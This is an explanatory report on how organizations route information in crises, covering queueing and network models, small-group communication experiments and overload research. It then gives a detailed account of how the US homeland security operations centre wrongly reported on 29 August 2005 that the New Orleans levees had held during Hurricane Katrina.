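Malone calls giving each district its own boats a product hierarchy. Like Galbraith's self-contained tasks, it saves messages but leaves some boats idle. If the county pools the boats under one manager, and the director passes requests to that manager, the boats are busier but each assignment takes more messages. Malone also considered a decentralized market, in which each district leader asks all the boat crews whether they are free and picks the best offer. That needs 200 lines of contact (5 leaders × 40 crews) and 82 messages per task.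 Adding a broker between the leaders and crews reduces this to 45 lines and four messages per task.

A broker saves a lot of communication, but everyone depends on that one person. If a boat crew drops out, the broker can send another, but if the broker collapses from exhaustion, work stops in all five districts. Malone found that the decentralized market was the least vulnerable to failure, because every leader can still reach every boat. Malone's assumptions did not settle whether separate districts are safer than a central pool. A breakdown in one district stays there, but that district may be unable to replace what it lost.

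Malone also analysed a *fully centralized hierarchy*, in which one manager decides both what to do and who should do it. Measured by messages alone, it ties for the lowest coordination cost, because the manager can make both decisions without sending a message. But if the five districts each need 12 tasks assigned an hour, that manager makes the decisions for all 60, while a district leader with separate boats makes them for only 12. Malone suggested that this decision load is one reason the form is rare in large organizations, and that computers might make it more common if they let one person handle more decisions.

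The model fit the broad history of American firms, which moved from small businesses in markets to centralized companies and then to companies with separate divisions. Malone called the forecasts about computers speculation based on theory.

### Adding up reports in parallel

In a queue, each case waits for a decision, but for some of the work at the centre, staff have to combine many reports into one picture before anybody can decide. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, studied this by treating managers as processors of limited capacity, like chips in a parallel computer. He measured a design by the number of processors and by the delay between receiving information and carrying out the decision.

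The task in the model is essentially addition. Suppose 64 villages each report how many people need shelter, and a clerk takes one step to add one number to a running total. One clerk needs 64 steps. If P clerks share N numbers equally, each adds N/P of them, and then they combine their subtotals in pairs. When P is a power of two that divides N evenly, the delay is

N/P + log₂P steps.

Eight clerks need 8 steps to compute their separate totals and 3 rounds to combine them, or 11 steps in all. Sixteen clerks need 8 steps in all, and 32 need 7. Going from one clerk to 8 therefore saves 53 steps, while going from 8 to 32 saves only 4. Adding more clerks beyond that does not help, because combining the totals takes up nearly all the time.

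Radner also considered a repeated regime, in which new batches keep arriving. Extra staff can then also help handle a faster flow of tasks, according to *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*. Even if they cannot shorten the delay for one batch, they can start on the next before their colleagues have finished.

Delegation may not reduce delay when the situation keeps changing. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* notes that a manager reading a subordinate's report is not looking at current data. Each layer of summary can therefore leave the top with older information. Situation reports during Hurricane Katrina had this problem.

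*The Firm as a Communication Network* (Bolton and Dewatripont, 1994) centres on the time people need to absorb messages. It assumes that people absorb information faster if they specialize in one type, but must then tell one another what they have learned. Suppose two analysts each read ten reports an hour, half about water levels and half about roads, at six minutes a report. If one reads only about water and the other only about roads, each report might take four minutes, which would save each analyst 20 minutes an hour. Specializing is worthwhile if they can brief each other in less time than that.

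In their results, efficient networks are centralized, and people delegate tasks to subordinates only when overloaded. An earlier version, *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1992), adds that a firm can economize by restricting who communicates with whom. This is an argument for keeping most messages away from the top of a crisis centre. But the model concerns the cost of processing information, and an official who restricts access to save time may also cut off the one person with bad news.

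### Sending only the hard problems upward

Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) explains why organizations refer only some problems to experts. Training everyone to solve every problem costs more than having front-line workers learn the common ones and pass the rest to a few experts, who spend time on each question even when they cannot answer it.

How many workers an expert can support depends on how much the workers know. Each crew in the flooded county meets five situations an hour, and the director needs ten minutes for each one they refer up. If crews handle 90 per cent themselves, each takes up five minutes of the director's hour, so one director can support 12 crews. At 95 per cent, one director can support 24, and at 98 per cent, 60. These figures leave the director no free time, so by the queueing formula they are too high. A county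 that wanted quick answers would have to give each director far fewer crews.

Garicano's model also implies that cheaper communication can lead workers to learn less and ask more. A radio link to the director could therefore add to the director's load, unless answers also become quicker to give. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg later reported in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* that early empirical studies had so far confirmed many of the main implications of this general approach, though those studies covered matters such as wages, trade and the growth of firms.

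Such a system has a harder time in a flood than in a factory, because rare problems suddenly become common and nobody has had time to train the crews. People may also be unable to tell at the start which problems are easy and which are hard. *Learning and Hierarchies in Service Systems*, by Bimpikis and Markakis, models this situation with junior and senior staff. Crews who refer a doubtful case immediately may waste the director's time on something trivial, but if they try it themselves first, a hard case reaches the director late.

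### Links that bypass the top

Dodds, Watts and Sabel (2003), in *Information exchange and the robustness of organizational networks*, objected that models like Radner's assume a task, such as addition, that people can split into independent parts. Many real problems are ambiguous, and people find out whom they need to talk to only as they work. In a strict hierarchy, a message between two distant units has to go up the chain to a superior they share, so the people at the top spend their time relaying messages.

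Dodds and colleagues simulated message traffic in a hierarchy of about 3,900 people, with five subordinates per manager, and added informal links in various patterns. People sent messages to one another at a set rate. Each person along the way passed a message to the contact closest to its target, or to the boss if no contact was any closer. The main measure was the share of all messages that passed through the busiest person.

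In a further test, anyone might need to reach anyone else, and each person could handle only a fixed number of messages. The table shows how large an organization could grow before its busiest member was overloaded.

| Where the extra links go | Approximate maximum size |
|---|---|
| Between people chosen at random | 1,600 |
| Between members of the same team | 1,800 |
| Between random people in different top-level divisions | 2,400 |
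| Mainly among people near the top | 5,500 |
| At every level, but more densely near the top | 9,300 |

Dodds and colleagues call the last pattern *multiscale*. In a flood, ministry officials would know each other well, district leaders would have direct contacts in other districts, and some crew leaders could ring an engineer in the next county. Links within teams do little by themselves to reduce the load at the top, because messages to other teams still pass through it. Links among the leaders help a great deal in some versions of the model, but in others adding more links makes the busiest person busier.

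About one extra link per person gave most of the multiscale pattern's benefit, whereas connecting everyone to everyone in the original network would take more than seven million links in total. This partly reconciles the result with Bolton and Dewatripont's case for restricting communication, since nearly all possible contacts remain unused. Multiscale networks also stayed connected when people dropped out, and began to break up only after Dodds and colleagues had removed the top four of the six levels.

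When the work split neatly, so that people needed to talk only to their own teams, all the patterns performed equally well. In an unchanging environment with no outside failures, the plain hierarchy was best because it used the fewest links. The case for informal contacts therefore depends on uncertainty, as it did in Galbraith's account.

In the simulation, every question has an answer, and everyone knows roughly where in the organization to find it. Getting answers can be harder in the first hours of a real crisis, when a crew leader may not know which agency to ask or may have a question nobody can answer.

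### What the arithmetic leaves out

If 10 cases arrive an hour and fatigue slows the director from 12 decisions an hour to 10.5 over a long shift, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision rises from 30 minutes to two hours. People can also speed up under pressure. *A flow model of corporate activity with delays* includes the observation that workers take fewer coffee breaks when they are busy, so a model with a fixed service rate may overstate the delay at first. But working faster may also change what people decide. Seshadri and Shapira (2001), in *Managerial Allocation*, cite earlier findings that people under time pressure give too much weight to negative cues.

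The standard queue model also treats cases as independent, so each one leaves for good once the director has decided it. In a flood, sending the pumps to one substation may reopen a decision about another. If one decision in five comes back for reconsideration, 10 new cases an hour become 12.5 cases to decide, more than the 12 a director can decide in that time. Rushing to shorten the queue may lengthen it if more decisions come back as a result.

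False reports take up as much time as true ones, and often more, because somebody has to check them. The clerks in Radner's model add up whatever numbers they receive, so if two villages both count the same 200 people in a school hall, the total will be 200 too high. Adding clerks would produce that total sooner but wouldn't correct it.

Even messages that the director ignores take up attention. If 60 irrelevant messages arrive each hour and each takes 20 seconds to dismiss, they use up 20 minutes, and a director who could have settled 12 cases in that hour can settle only 8. If 6 real cases arrive each hour, the average time to a decision rises from 10 minutes to 30. If 10 arrive, which the director could have handled without the irrelevant messages, the backlog grows without limit.

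## What have experiments shown about overload and central coordination?

In the queueing formulas, a director works at a steady pace no matter how many cases are waiting. In the late 1940s, Alex Bavelas and his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began testing how real people perform when messages have to pass through one person.

The best-known of these experiments is by Harold Leavitt, who published the results in 1951. *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (Leavitt, 1949) describes how he seated five students around a table with partitions between them, so that they could communicate only by pushing written cards through slots. Each student's list had five of six possible symbols, and only one symbol appeared on all five lists. Each problem ended when every student had flicked a switch for the symbol they believed was the common one.

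Leavitt created four networks by blocking some of the slots. In the wheel, four students could write only to a fifth at the centre. In the circle, each could write to two neighbours. The chain was a line of five, and the Y was a line with a fork at one end. Twenty groups, five for each network, each solved 15 problems in a session of about 50 minutes.

Any of these networks needs at least eight messages, four to collect the information in one place and four to send out the answer. In theory, the circle could finish in three rounds, the fewest possible for five people, if its members swapped information in the right order and sent 14 messages. But the circle groups never settled on a consistent system, and most members kept writing until they received an answer or could work one out. The wheel groups were sending everything to the centre by the fourth or fifth problem.

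| Average per group | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest correct solution (seconds) | 50.4 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| Fewest messages in a correct solution | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors in all 15 problems | 16.6 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Errors in the last 8 problems | 7.6 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Members' enjoyment of their job (0–100) | 65.6 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 46.7 |

Solution times varied so much within each network that only the fastest times differed clearly between networks, and Leavitt did not think the experiment had really tested speed.

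One group caused most of the wheel's errors. Many students found they could save time by sending the one symbol they lacked instead of the five they had. The man at the centre of this group did not understand the shortcut, mistook the missing symbols for answers and passed them on to everybody. The others could write only to him, and the confusion lasted several problems. In another case, a wheel member who suggested the shortcut was told not to use it. Circle members made more mistakes, but they corrected 61 per cent of them, a higher share than in any other network.

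### When the hub has to think

Matching symbols is easy for the person at the centre, who only has to compare five short lists. In the 1950s the psychologist Marvin Shaw gave similar groups harder problems, including arithmetic, and found that centralized networks tended to lose their advantage. He attributed this to *saturation*, in which the person at the centre has to read, answer and relay messages while also trying to solve the problem. A flood director might easily track free boats for five districts, but struggle to do that while working out why water has appeared in basements that should be dry.

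Shane noted in *A Simulation Study of One and Two Level Hierarchical Communication Networks* that about twenty years of these experiments had produced inconsistent results on productivity, and suggested that the sessions, at 60 problems or fewer, may have been too short. A short session may mostly measure how quickly a group finds a system, which would favour the wheel because its layout makes the system obvious. Crino, White and Porfert reported a pilot study in *Simulation* in which people made management decisions in a computer simulation and communicated mainly by office telephone. The chain outperformed the wheel, which agrees with Shaw, though a pilot study is weak support.

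### What overloaded people do

In 1960, James G. Miller proposed that overload produces similar performance curves in living systems of every size, from cells to whole societies. In these curves, output at first keeps pace with rising input, then levels off, and falls towards zero if input keeps rising. Taylor (1971) explains the hypothesis and reviews the evidence in *A Revised Approach to the Problem of Information Overload*.

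In an experiment Taylor describes, Alluisi, Muller and Fitts (1957) showed people numerals on a screen at increasing speed. They made more errors as the speed rose, and the amount of information they transmitted correctly levelled off and then declined. Single nerve cells behave somewhat similarly. A cat's motor neuron responded to every electrical pulse at 28 pulses a second, but only to every second pulse at 42 and every fourth at 91, so its output fell slightly even though the input more than tripled.

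If the same happens to a flood director, the queueing results are too optimistic. With 15 cases arriving an hour, a drop from 12 decisions an hour to nine would make the backlog grow twice as fast.

Miller listed seven ways of coping with overload. A duty officer with too many messages might skip some (omission), record one under the wrong district (error) or leave others for later (queuing). The officer might also read only messages from hospitals (filtering), report "several streets" instead of counting them (approximation), share the work with a colleague (multiple channels) or leave the room (escape). Miller thought these adjustments let output decline gradually instead of collapsing. But a crew waiting for a reply cannot tell whether the officer has queued its message, filtered it out or missed it.

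Filtering seems to work better when people know in advance what to look for. Taylor describes experiments in which people heard two questions at once. They usually managed to answer the right one if the experimenter had already announced which voice to answer, but did much worse if the instruction came afterwards. A command centre would probably do better to agree on what counts as urgent before the messages arrive.

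Taylor accepts that people break down under heavy load but, following the psychologist Donald Laming, rejects Miller's explanation that they have exceeded a fixed channel capacity. In information theory, capacity assumes that the sender has the best possible code and as much time as needed to use it, and someone who must react immediately has neither. Practice also changes the limit. Mowbray and Rhoades (1959) found that people at first reacted more slowly to one of four possible lights than to one of two, but that enough practice removed the difference. A trained watch officer may therefore cope with far more messages than a newcomer, at least if the messages are of familiar kinds.

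Outside the laboratory, Richard Meier described how information processing at the American Stock Exchange broke down in 1959 after orders suddenly quadrupled. Taylor cites this as support for the overload hypothesis. However, a stock exchange mostly handles large numbers of similar orders, while a crisis centre also receives reports that nobody knows how to classify.

### Professional responders and the cost of a summary

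The experiment closest to a real crisis team is by Van de Walle, Brugghemans and Comes (2016), in *Improving situation awareness in crisis response teams*. They ran sixteen 50-minute exercises at Belgian fire and rescue schools. Each team had a coordinator and three commanding officers, one each for fire, police and medical services, all of whom had worked on real crises in the previous two years. The teams dealt with either a derailed train leaking hazardous materials near a scout event or a firebomb attack on a crowded bar.

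In half the exercises, every message went to the coordinator, who decided what to pass on. In the rest, each officer received the messages for their own service and the coordinator received none directly. Half the teams in each arrangement also got what Van de Walle and colleagues called "enriched" information, a summary every five minutes that contained only what the team had already received.

Every ten minutes the exercise paused, and each person used seven-point scales to rate their understanding of the situation (U), the demand on their attention (D) and how much attention they had available (A). Their situational awareness score was

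SA = U − (D − A),

which can range from −5 to 13. Two experienced crisis managers watched each team and rated it in the same way.

| Arrangement | Three officers | Coordinator | Whole team | Observers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to officers, no summaries | 3.80 | 2.30 | 3.43 | 1.55 |
| Direct to officers, with summaries | 4.18 | 4.65 | 4.30 | 2.35 |
| Through coordinator, no summaries | 5.07 | 3.70 | 4.73 | 3.50 |
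| Through coordinator, with summaries | 4.40 | 0.70 | 3.48 | 3.18 |

Without summaries, sending everything through the coordinator raised the team's average by 1.30 points, or about half a standard deviation. Adding summaries to the centralized teams removed nearly all of that gain. The coordinators' scores fell by three points, which accounts for 60 per cent of the drop in the team average. They rated the demand on their attention at 6.75 out of 7.

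A likely reason is that these coordinators were already receiving every message, so a summary was one more thing to read. In the decentralized teams, the coordinator received no direct messages, so the summary may have provided an overview they otherwise lacked. Coordinators' scores in those teams rose from 2.30 to 4.65, though the difference was not significant on the stricter of the two tests that Van de Walle and colleagues used.

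In centralized teams, fire and police officers scored lower with summaries, but medical officers' scores rose from 4.05 to 6.05, the highest of any role in the experiment. Each arrangement had only four people in each role, so these differences may be due to chance.

Van de Walle and colleagues suggest central routing without summaries when a team must act very fast and its members can work fairly independently. They prefer direct distribution with summaries when many organizations are involved or members must cooperate closely. The usual practice, in which officers receive raw information for their own service, gave the lowest team average, although centralized teams with summaries did hardly better.

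These scores record how well informed people felt, and the experiment did not measure whether they made better decisions. The observers' overall ratings did not differ significantly between the arrangements. The observers thought the centralized teams with summaries understood the situation best, but those teams rated their own understanding lowest. The statistical tests also treated 320 ratings as independent, although they came from 16 teams whose members each gave five, so the differences probably look more certain than they are.

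### Leaders, experts and leaderless teams

Even when information is routed centrally, the leader may not dominate the decision. The threat-rigidity thesis predicts that a threat concentrates influence among people who already have power. *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* reports a test with 40 teams, each with a leader, an expert and a third member with no power. People were more likely to name the expert as the most influential member when the expert was competent, and the leader when the expert was incompetent. The groups usually made the correct choice in either case.

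This counts against the idea that control always passes to whoever is in charge during a crisis. But three people in a discussion can judge whether the expert is competent, whereas a minister who reads that an embankment will hold until midnight may never have met the hydrologist who made that judgement.

Military researchers have compared larger teams using ELICIT, a computer game in which 17 players act as intelligence analysts. They receive 68 clues about a fictional terrorist attack and have to work out who will attack what target, where, and when. No player gets enough clues to solve the problem alone.

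Leweling and Nissen (2007), in *Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations*, ran 16 sessions with 68 people, mostly graduate students, all of whom had served in the military or government. In the hierarchy, an overall leader supervised four team leaders, each with three analysts. Each team could open only one of four shared screens, and only the overall leader could open them all. In the "edge" organization, nobody was in charge and everyone could open every screen.

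On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is fastest, edge players averaged 0.47 for speed and players in hierarchies 0.33, a difference of about nine minutes. Accuracy was almost the same, at 0.69 and 0.66.

In half the sessions, players could also send each other handwritten postcards stating their current theory of the attack. Accuracy was higher in those sessions (0.72 against 0.61). When players exchanged only clues, hierarchies were as fast as edge teams. With postcards, edge teams were about as fast as before, but hierarchies were some 14 minutes slower, and their speed score was 0.25 instead of 0.47. Players in a hierarchy could send postcards only to their immediate superior or subordinates, so people with conflicting theories often could not write to each other. This fits Daft and Lengel's argument that impersonal channels suit facts better than disagreements over what the facts mean.

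The sessions without postcards are weak evidence, however, because the edge team was mostly doctoral students in information science and the hierarchy was mostly people with a special operations or intelligence background. The sessions with postcards allow a better comparison because two groups each played in both forms. One group's speed score fell from 0.50 to 0.15 when it moved from the edge form to the hierarchy, and the other's rose from 0.16 to 0.40 when it moved the opposite way, so practice alone can't explain both changes.

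Even so, the edge teams may not have been very decentralized. Stanton, Walker and Sorensen, in *Phase Space Shifts in Command Structures in Networked Systems*, used ELICIT records from seven sites, including Singapore, Portugal and West Point, to map who communicated with whom. Communication in both hierarchies and edge teams was close to a star, with one person at the centre as in Leavitt's wheel, and the edge teams were often more star-like than the hierarchies. Stanton and colleagues attribute this to the task, which has a fixed answer and rewards collecting all the clues in one place. They suggest testing teams on a changing problem with no fixed end. *It's a small world after all* (2012), a later analysis of multinational ELICIT data, again classifies both kinds of team similarly, and describes their communication as "small world" networks, in which a few steps connect any two people.

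ELICIT therefore seems mostly to compare a hub imposed by the rules with one that players create themselves. The second kind can shift to whoever is best placed, which may be why the edge teams were faster.

In *Y is best*, Sorensen and Stanton (2013) also found that a team's performance was related to its structure. They favoured the Y, the network in which Leavitt's groups made the fewest errors. Teams did better when they had more "distributed" situational awareness, meaning that knowledge of the situation was spread across the team instead of held by one person. Sorensen's thesis adds that the more effective teams communicated a great deal. So heavy message traffic is not in itself a sign of overload, though these correlations cannot show whether communicating more made the teams better.

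### From puzzles to command centres

*The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance* describes Leavitt's kind of experiment as a prototype of situations in government and business in which people hold separate pieces of information, combine them, make a decision and issue orders. People in a crisis centre do the same. According to the paper, however, the design leaves out the complexities of large organizations.

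The small scale of the experiments is not a serious problem for some questions, because the group leading a national crisis response is also small, and ministers can read no faster than the Belgian fire officers. The finding that summaries can burden someone who already sees every message could well hold in a national centre, though it needs repeating with more teams. The danger that one person at the hub misreads a message and misleads everyone else could well exist there too.

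The experiments are a much poorer guide to how a whole country should organize its response. Leavitt's students had accurate information and, between them, everything they needed, whereas in a flood some reports are wrong and others never arrive. Reports also pass through several tiers before they reach a minister, but most of these teams had only one or two. None of the participants had to fear a public inquiry, so the experiments leave out the fear of blame that can drive decisions upward. In most of the experiments, the participants' decisions also did not change the facts they had to interpret next.

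The experiments' short length could bias the results in either direction. Over several days, a decentralized team might develop the system that Leavitt's circle groups never found in 50 minutes, and a coordinator who could just about cope for 50 minutes might become exhausted.

Field observation avoids some of these problems. Militello, Patterson and colleagues (2007), in *Information flow during crisis management*, observed two exercises in county emergency operations centres. The staff came from local government, fire and police services, hospitals, utilities and the Red Cross, and worked as a team only during emergencies. They had to find resources for responders, arrange transport for casualties, track deaths and set up shelters during the same event. Leavitt's students, by contrast, worked on one problem at a time and had no employers with competing priorities.

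Watching two exercises can show where people struggle to coordinate, but not whether another arrangement would have worked better. Counties already run such exercises, so researchers could route messages through a coordinator in some and directly to each service in others, then compare how long decisions took and how many came too late.

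## What went wrong in the national operations centre during Hurricane Katrina?

Hurricane Katrina came ashore in Louisiana at 6:10 a.m. on Monday 29 August 2005. Levees in New Orleans broke that morning, and most of the city flooded. At 5 p.m. the government centre in Washington responsible for keeping national leaders informed reported that the levees had held.

The Homeland Security Operations Center was part of the Department of Homeland Security, which the United States set up after the attacks of September 2001. Its director, Matthew Broderick, was a retired Marine general who had run operations centres at every level from battalion to headquarters. The centre had about 300 people, with some 45 federal, state and local agencies represented, according to the *Statement of Brigadier General Matthew Broderick* (2006). It reported to the homeland security secretary, Michael Chertoff, and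 to the White House. During a hurricane it issued situation reports at 5 a.m. and 5 p.m., and spot reports in between.

The operations centre most needed to find out whether the levees had broken. When water only spills over the top of a levee (overtopping), the flooding stops once the surge recedes, but when the levee breaks (a breach), water keeps coming in until it is level with the lake beside the city. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), a House of Representatives select committee's report, explains that a breach which flooded much of New Orleans would mean evacuating everyone still there.

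### Monday 29 August, hour by hour

The fullest record of the day is *Lack of Situational Awareness*, chapter 19 of the 2006 report by the Senate's homeland security committee. Times are in New Orleans time (Central), an hour behind Washington. The table lists some of the reports sent before the 5 p.m. situation report.

| Time | Report | Did the operations centre receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| 8:14 a.m. | The National Weather Service's New Orleans office reports a breach on the Industrial Canal | No evidence that it did |
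| 9:00 a.m. | Louis Dabdoub, a department security adviser in the city, reports people trapped in attics and infers ten feet of water | Yes |
| 10:13 a.m. | White House staff report that a levee has reportedly breached, with six to eight feet of water in the Ninth Ward | Apparently not |
| 10:41 a.m. | The Transportation Security Administration passes on the Weather Service's report of a broken levee | Yes |
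| 11:40 a.m. | The Weather Service urges people sheltering in attics to take an axe, so they can cut their way out | No evidence that it did |
| 12:51 p.m. | The Coast Guard reports a breach and three to eight feet of water in the Ninth Ward | Yes |
| 1:14 p.m. | A department security adviser passes on a fire department report of a breach on the 17th Street Canal | Apparently |
| 4:00 p.m. | The Weather Service's regional headquarters reports breaches on both canals, one several hundred metres long | Yes |

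The centre did pass on some early warnings. At 8:25 a.m. it issued a spot report, based on the mayor's press conference, about water coming over the levees in the Ninth Ward. A second, at 10:22, described rising water at a National Guard barracks there and noted that nobody knew whether the cause was a breach or overtopping. It also reported that the emergency call centres in two parishes (Louisiana's counties) had closed. Ten minutes later somebody e-mailed that news to Chertoff's deputy, Michael Jackson, and chief of staff, John Wood.

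At 11 a.m. the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the same department, held its daily video conference. Chertoff took part, and an officer from the operations centre monitored the call. William Lokey, FEMA's lead official in Louisiana, described eight to ten feet of water in St. Bernard Parish. When Joe Hagin, the White House deputy chief of staff, asked about the levees, Governor Kathleen Blanco mentioned an unconfirmed report of water coming over them. She said she thought they had not breached, but that this could change.

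The Senate committee found nothing else that the centre sent out before 5 p.m. But a log of White House documents in *A Failure of Initiative* includes another report from the centre, at 2:20 p.m., with the entry "No levee failures reported". The log's times appear to be Eastern, so that would be 1:20 p.m. in New Orleans, half an hour after the Coast Guard's message about a breach arrived.

The 5 p.m. situation report then stated that "preliminary reports indicate the levees in New Orleans have not been breached", and that an assessment was still pending. It mentioned flooding in the city but not how bad it was. Blanco's remark on the video call was the only source the Senate committee could find for this claim about the levees, despite an extensive search. If that was the source, this was an extreme case of uncertainty absorption, because one governor's guarded opinion had become several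 "preliminary reports".

The committee blamed the operations centre for the sentence, but its footnotes attribute the text to a FEMA national situation report, and Broderick later testified that the report of no breaches "came up to us". The centre may have repeated FEMA's mistake without checking it against the messages it already had.

It was the last report Secretary Chertoff received that day, and he went to bed believing that the levees were intact and the worst had not happened. Broderick also went home reassured, after seeing television footage of people drinking and celebrating in the French Quarter, which stands on higher ground than most of the city.

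That evening the centre issued three much more accurate spot reports. The first, at 6:35 p.m., described a small breach at the 17th Street Canal, another breach elsewhere and failed pumping stations. The second, at 9:30, came from Marty Bahamonde, the only FEMA official in New Orleans, who had flown over the city in a Coast Guard helicopter. He had seen a quarter-mile breach and estimated that at least two-thirds of the city was under water. The third, at 10:47, put the number of homes affected by flooding at about 136,000.

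These went by e-mail to many officials, but few of those the committee interviewed remembered seeing them. Chertoff did not use e-mail, and nobody at the centre telephoned to make sure he knew. Wood received another warning by e-mail at 8:29 p.m., about extensive flooding, and at 10:05 Patrick Rhode, FEMA's acting deputy director, e-mailed Jackson about the broken levee. Neither Wood nor Jackson recalled reading these messages that night.

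Chertoff later criticized Rhode for using e-mail, and told the committee that Rhode should have notified the operations centre, which could reach the secretary by telephone at any hour. But *Lack of Situational Awareness* points out that the centre had issued Bahamonde's account 35 minutes before Rhode sent his e-mail.

Many officials also trusted situation reports more than spot reports. Broderick told investigators that the accurate 6:35 p.m. spot report would not have caused him much concern, because the situation report had already said, incorrectly, that there were no breaches.

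### How old the news was

FEMA had to send its contribution to the operations centre three hours before each situation report. To meet that deadline, it set an internal cutoff two hours earlier. Its part of the 5 p.m. report therefore closed at noon, and its part of the 5 a.m. report at midnight.

The regular reports came out every 12 hours and closed 5 hours beforehand, so news was between 5 and 17 hours old when it first appeared in one, with an average of 11 hours if events happened evenly through the day. If a levee broke at 12:05 p.m., the news would miss the noon cutoff for the 5 p.m. report and first appear at 5 a.m. the next day, almost 17 hours after the event, unless a spot report carried it sooner.

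More frequent reports would have helped, but with the same five-hour cut-off, news would always have been at least five hours old. With a report every three hours, it would have been five to eight hours old. With two reports a day and a one-hour cut-off, it would have been one to 13 hours old.

*The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina*, the White House's own review, estimated that about 80 per cent of New Orleans flooded over roughly 18 hours, which was about as long as the slowest news took to appear. FEMA's staff could correctly report that a street was dry, and it could be under several feet of water by the time anyone read the report.

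This delay does not explain the mistake at 5 p.m. The Weather Service had reported a breach almost four hours before FEMA's noon cut-off, and the operations centre had received the same news directly from the Transportation Security Administration at 10:41. The Coast Guard's message also came directly to the centre, so FEMA's deadlines did not delay it.

The Weather Service's 4 p.m. report is the most puzzling case. The Defense Department's desk inside the centre forwarded it to senior Pentagon officials, so someone there had read it. The Senate chapter says this happened at 5:25 p.m., but a footnote gives that time as Eastern. It would have been 4:25 in New Orleans, before the situation report came out. The centre's leaders apparently did not notice the Weather Service report that night. At 5 a.m. on Tuesday, 13 hours after the report was issued, the centre repeated its account of the breaches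 word for word.

The centre was also slow to pass information on. Two senior FEMA officials told the House committee that FEMA headquarters sent reports up to the operations centre but got nothing back. On Thursday Kirstjen Nielsen, who handled preparedness and response on the White House homeland security staff, complained that the information reaching her office was out of date because the centre had already updated it.

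### The White House waits for confirmation

The White House had its own warning long before the situation report. *Government Response*, another chapter of the Senate report, describes how, at 10:13 a.m. on Monday, White House homeland security staff circulated a message reporting a broken levee. The recipients included Hagin and the president's homeland security adviser, Frances Townsend. The message apparently never went to the operations centre, so for much of Monday some of the president's advisers had news that they had not shared with the centre that was supposed to inform them.

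Bahamonde's flight should have settled the matter. According to *A Failure of Initiative*, Coast Guard officers took him up because they thought he had a direct line to the White House, which would be quicker than their own chain of command. At about 7 p.m. he called Michael Brown, FEMA's director, and described the flooding for 10 to 15 minutes. Bahamonde testified that Brown asked no questions, thanked him and said he would call the White House.

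White House officials did not consider the breach confirmed until a situation report arrived at 5:33 a.m. on Tuesday. The House committee counted this as an 11-hour wait. Confirmation came about six and a half hours after the White House received the spot report of Bahamonde's flight, at 11:02 p.m. on Monday, and more than 19 hours after its own staff's message that morning.

Ken Rapuano, Townsend's deputy, explained that an earlier Army Corps of Engineers report had not confirmed any breach, that Bahamonde's account was one person's observation, and that overtopping and a breach can be difficult to tell apart. Such caution is reasonable with a first report from the ground, but Bahamonde had seen the breach from the air and given its length and location. Nine Coast Guard helicopters were also operating over the city by Monday evening. Officials could have asked the crews for a second opinion,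 though the House committee could not establish whether any of the crews' observations reached the operations centre that night.

### The crowd at the Convention Center

On Tuesday the mayor opened the New Orleans Convention Center as a shelter because the Superdome stadium was overcrowded. He apparently didn't tell other officials. National Guard patrols came across about 15,000 people there on Wednesday. By that evening television reporters were describing thousands of people without help.

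On Wednesday evening Broderick heard reports of the crowd at the Convention Center, but he testified that the operations centre at first confused the building with the Superdome and was still trying to distinguish the two on Thursday. Chertoff learned of the crowd at 1 p.m. on Thursday, when a radio interviewer asked him about it, and he initially treated it as a rumour. The centre's own reports did not mention the crowd until Friday morning.

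This time, on Thursday, Broderick sent the head of the Federal Protective Service to look. The official reported about a thousand people, with food, water and police present. Broderick suspected that the official had not realised how large the building was. The Senate committee also interviewed the official, but found his memory inconsistent with the documents and with other witnesses.

According to the White House log, the department's briefing points put the crowd at about 1,000 early on Friday, and seven hours later the department reported 25,000. Some of that difference may reflect new arrivals, but the Guard had counted 15,000 two days earlier. The official confirmation was much less accurate than the television reports it was meant to check.

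### Louisiana's swamped centre

Louisiana's emergency operations centre, in Baton Rouge, had very different problems from the national centre. It was much closer to the disaster, could draw on thousands of National Guard troops and local officials, and did not have to persuade people to report. Local responders relied on it to process their requests for help, so they sent it more requests than it could handle.

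The centre's situation report grew from nine pages on Sunday morning, the day before landfall, to 75 pages by Wednesday evening. At an assumed two minutes a page, the reading time would have risen from 18 minutes to two and a half hours, and staff updated the report several times a day. William Doran, the centre's operations manager, testified that staff were "rapidly overwhelmed" and struggled to separate good information from bad before setting priorities.

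Conditions in the building made the work harder. The main room could hold about 50 people, but *A Failure of Initiative* reports that about 200 were in it, and between 750 and 1,000 in the whole building. A FEMA official counted 40 trained full-time staff, or 20 for each 12-hour shift. National Guard members who had not trained as emergency managers filled many of the gaps. The computers slowed down until technicians added two servers, and the telephone always seemed to be busy. Politicians and celebrities visited with camera crews. On Tuesday and Wednesday, a consultant's staff were teaching people in the room the Incident Command System, a standard way of organizing an emergency response.

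Some of the overload arose because the centre had no way to sort messages. It received many emergency calls from people who appeared to need rescuing, but it had no plan for recording where they were. Staff handed the calls to Robbie Duthu, the representative of the state's wildlife and fisheries department. With help from the state geological survey, he worked out how to plot the calls on a map, which rescuers then received every day.

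Louisiana's centre also had too little information. After a conference call on Monday morning, the parishes lost their communications, and the centre did not manage to hold another until 9 September, 11 days later. It was slow to learn about the crowds at the Convention Center and at a motorway junction where rescuers were leaving people. Leaders could also be unaware of information that was physically close to them. Blanco apparently did not know about the reports of breaches when she told the video conference that the levees were intact.

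Officials disagreed about how badly the centre performed. Brown called the state dysfunctional, while Jeff Smith, the state's coordinating officer, insisted it was always clear who was in charge. The House committee thought the calls recorded before landfall sounded orderly, but the recordings do not cover the hours just after landfall.

Alabama's centre kept working throughout. On Monday night, police in Mobile used the state's request-tracking software to ask for search and rescue vehicles, and staff marked the request complete 71 minutes later. But the storm damaged Alabama far less, so this does not show that the same software would have kept Louisiana's centre working.

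### Weighing the explanations

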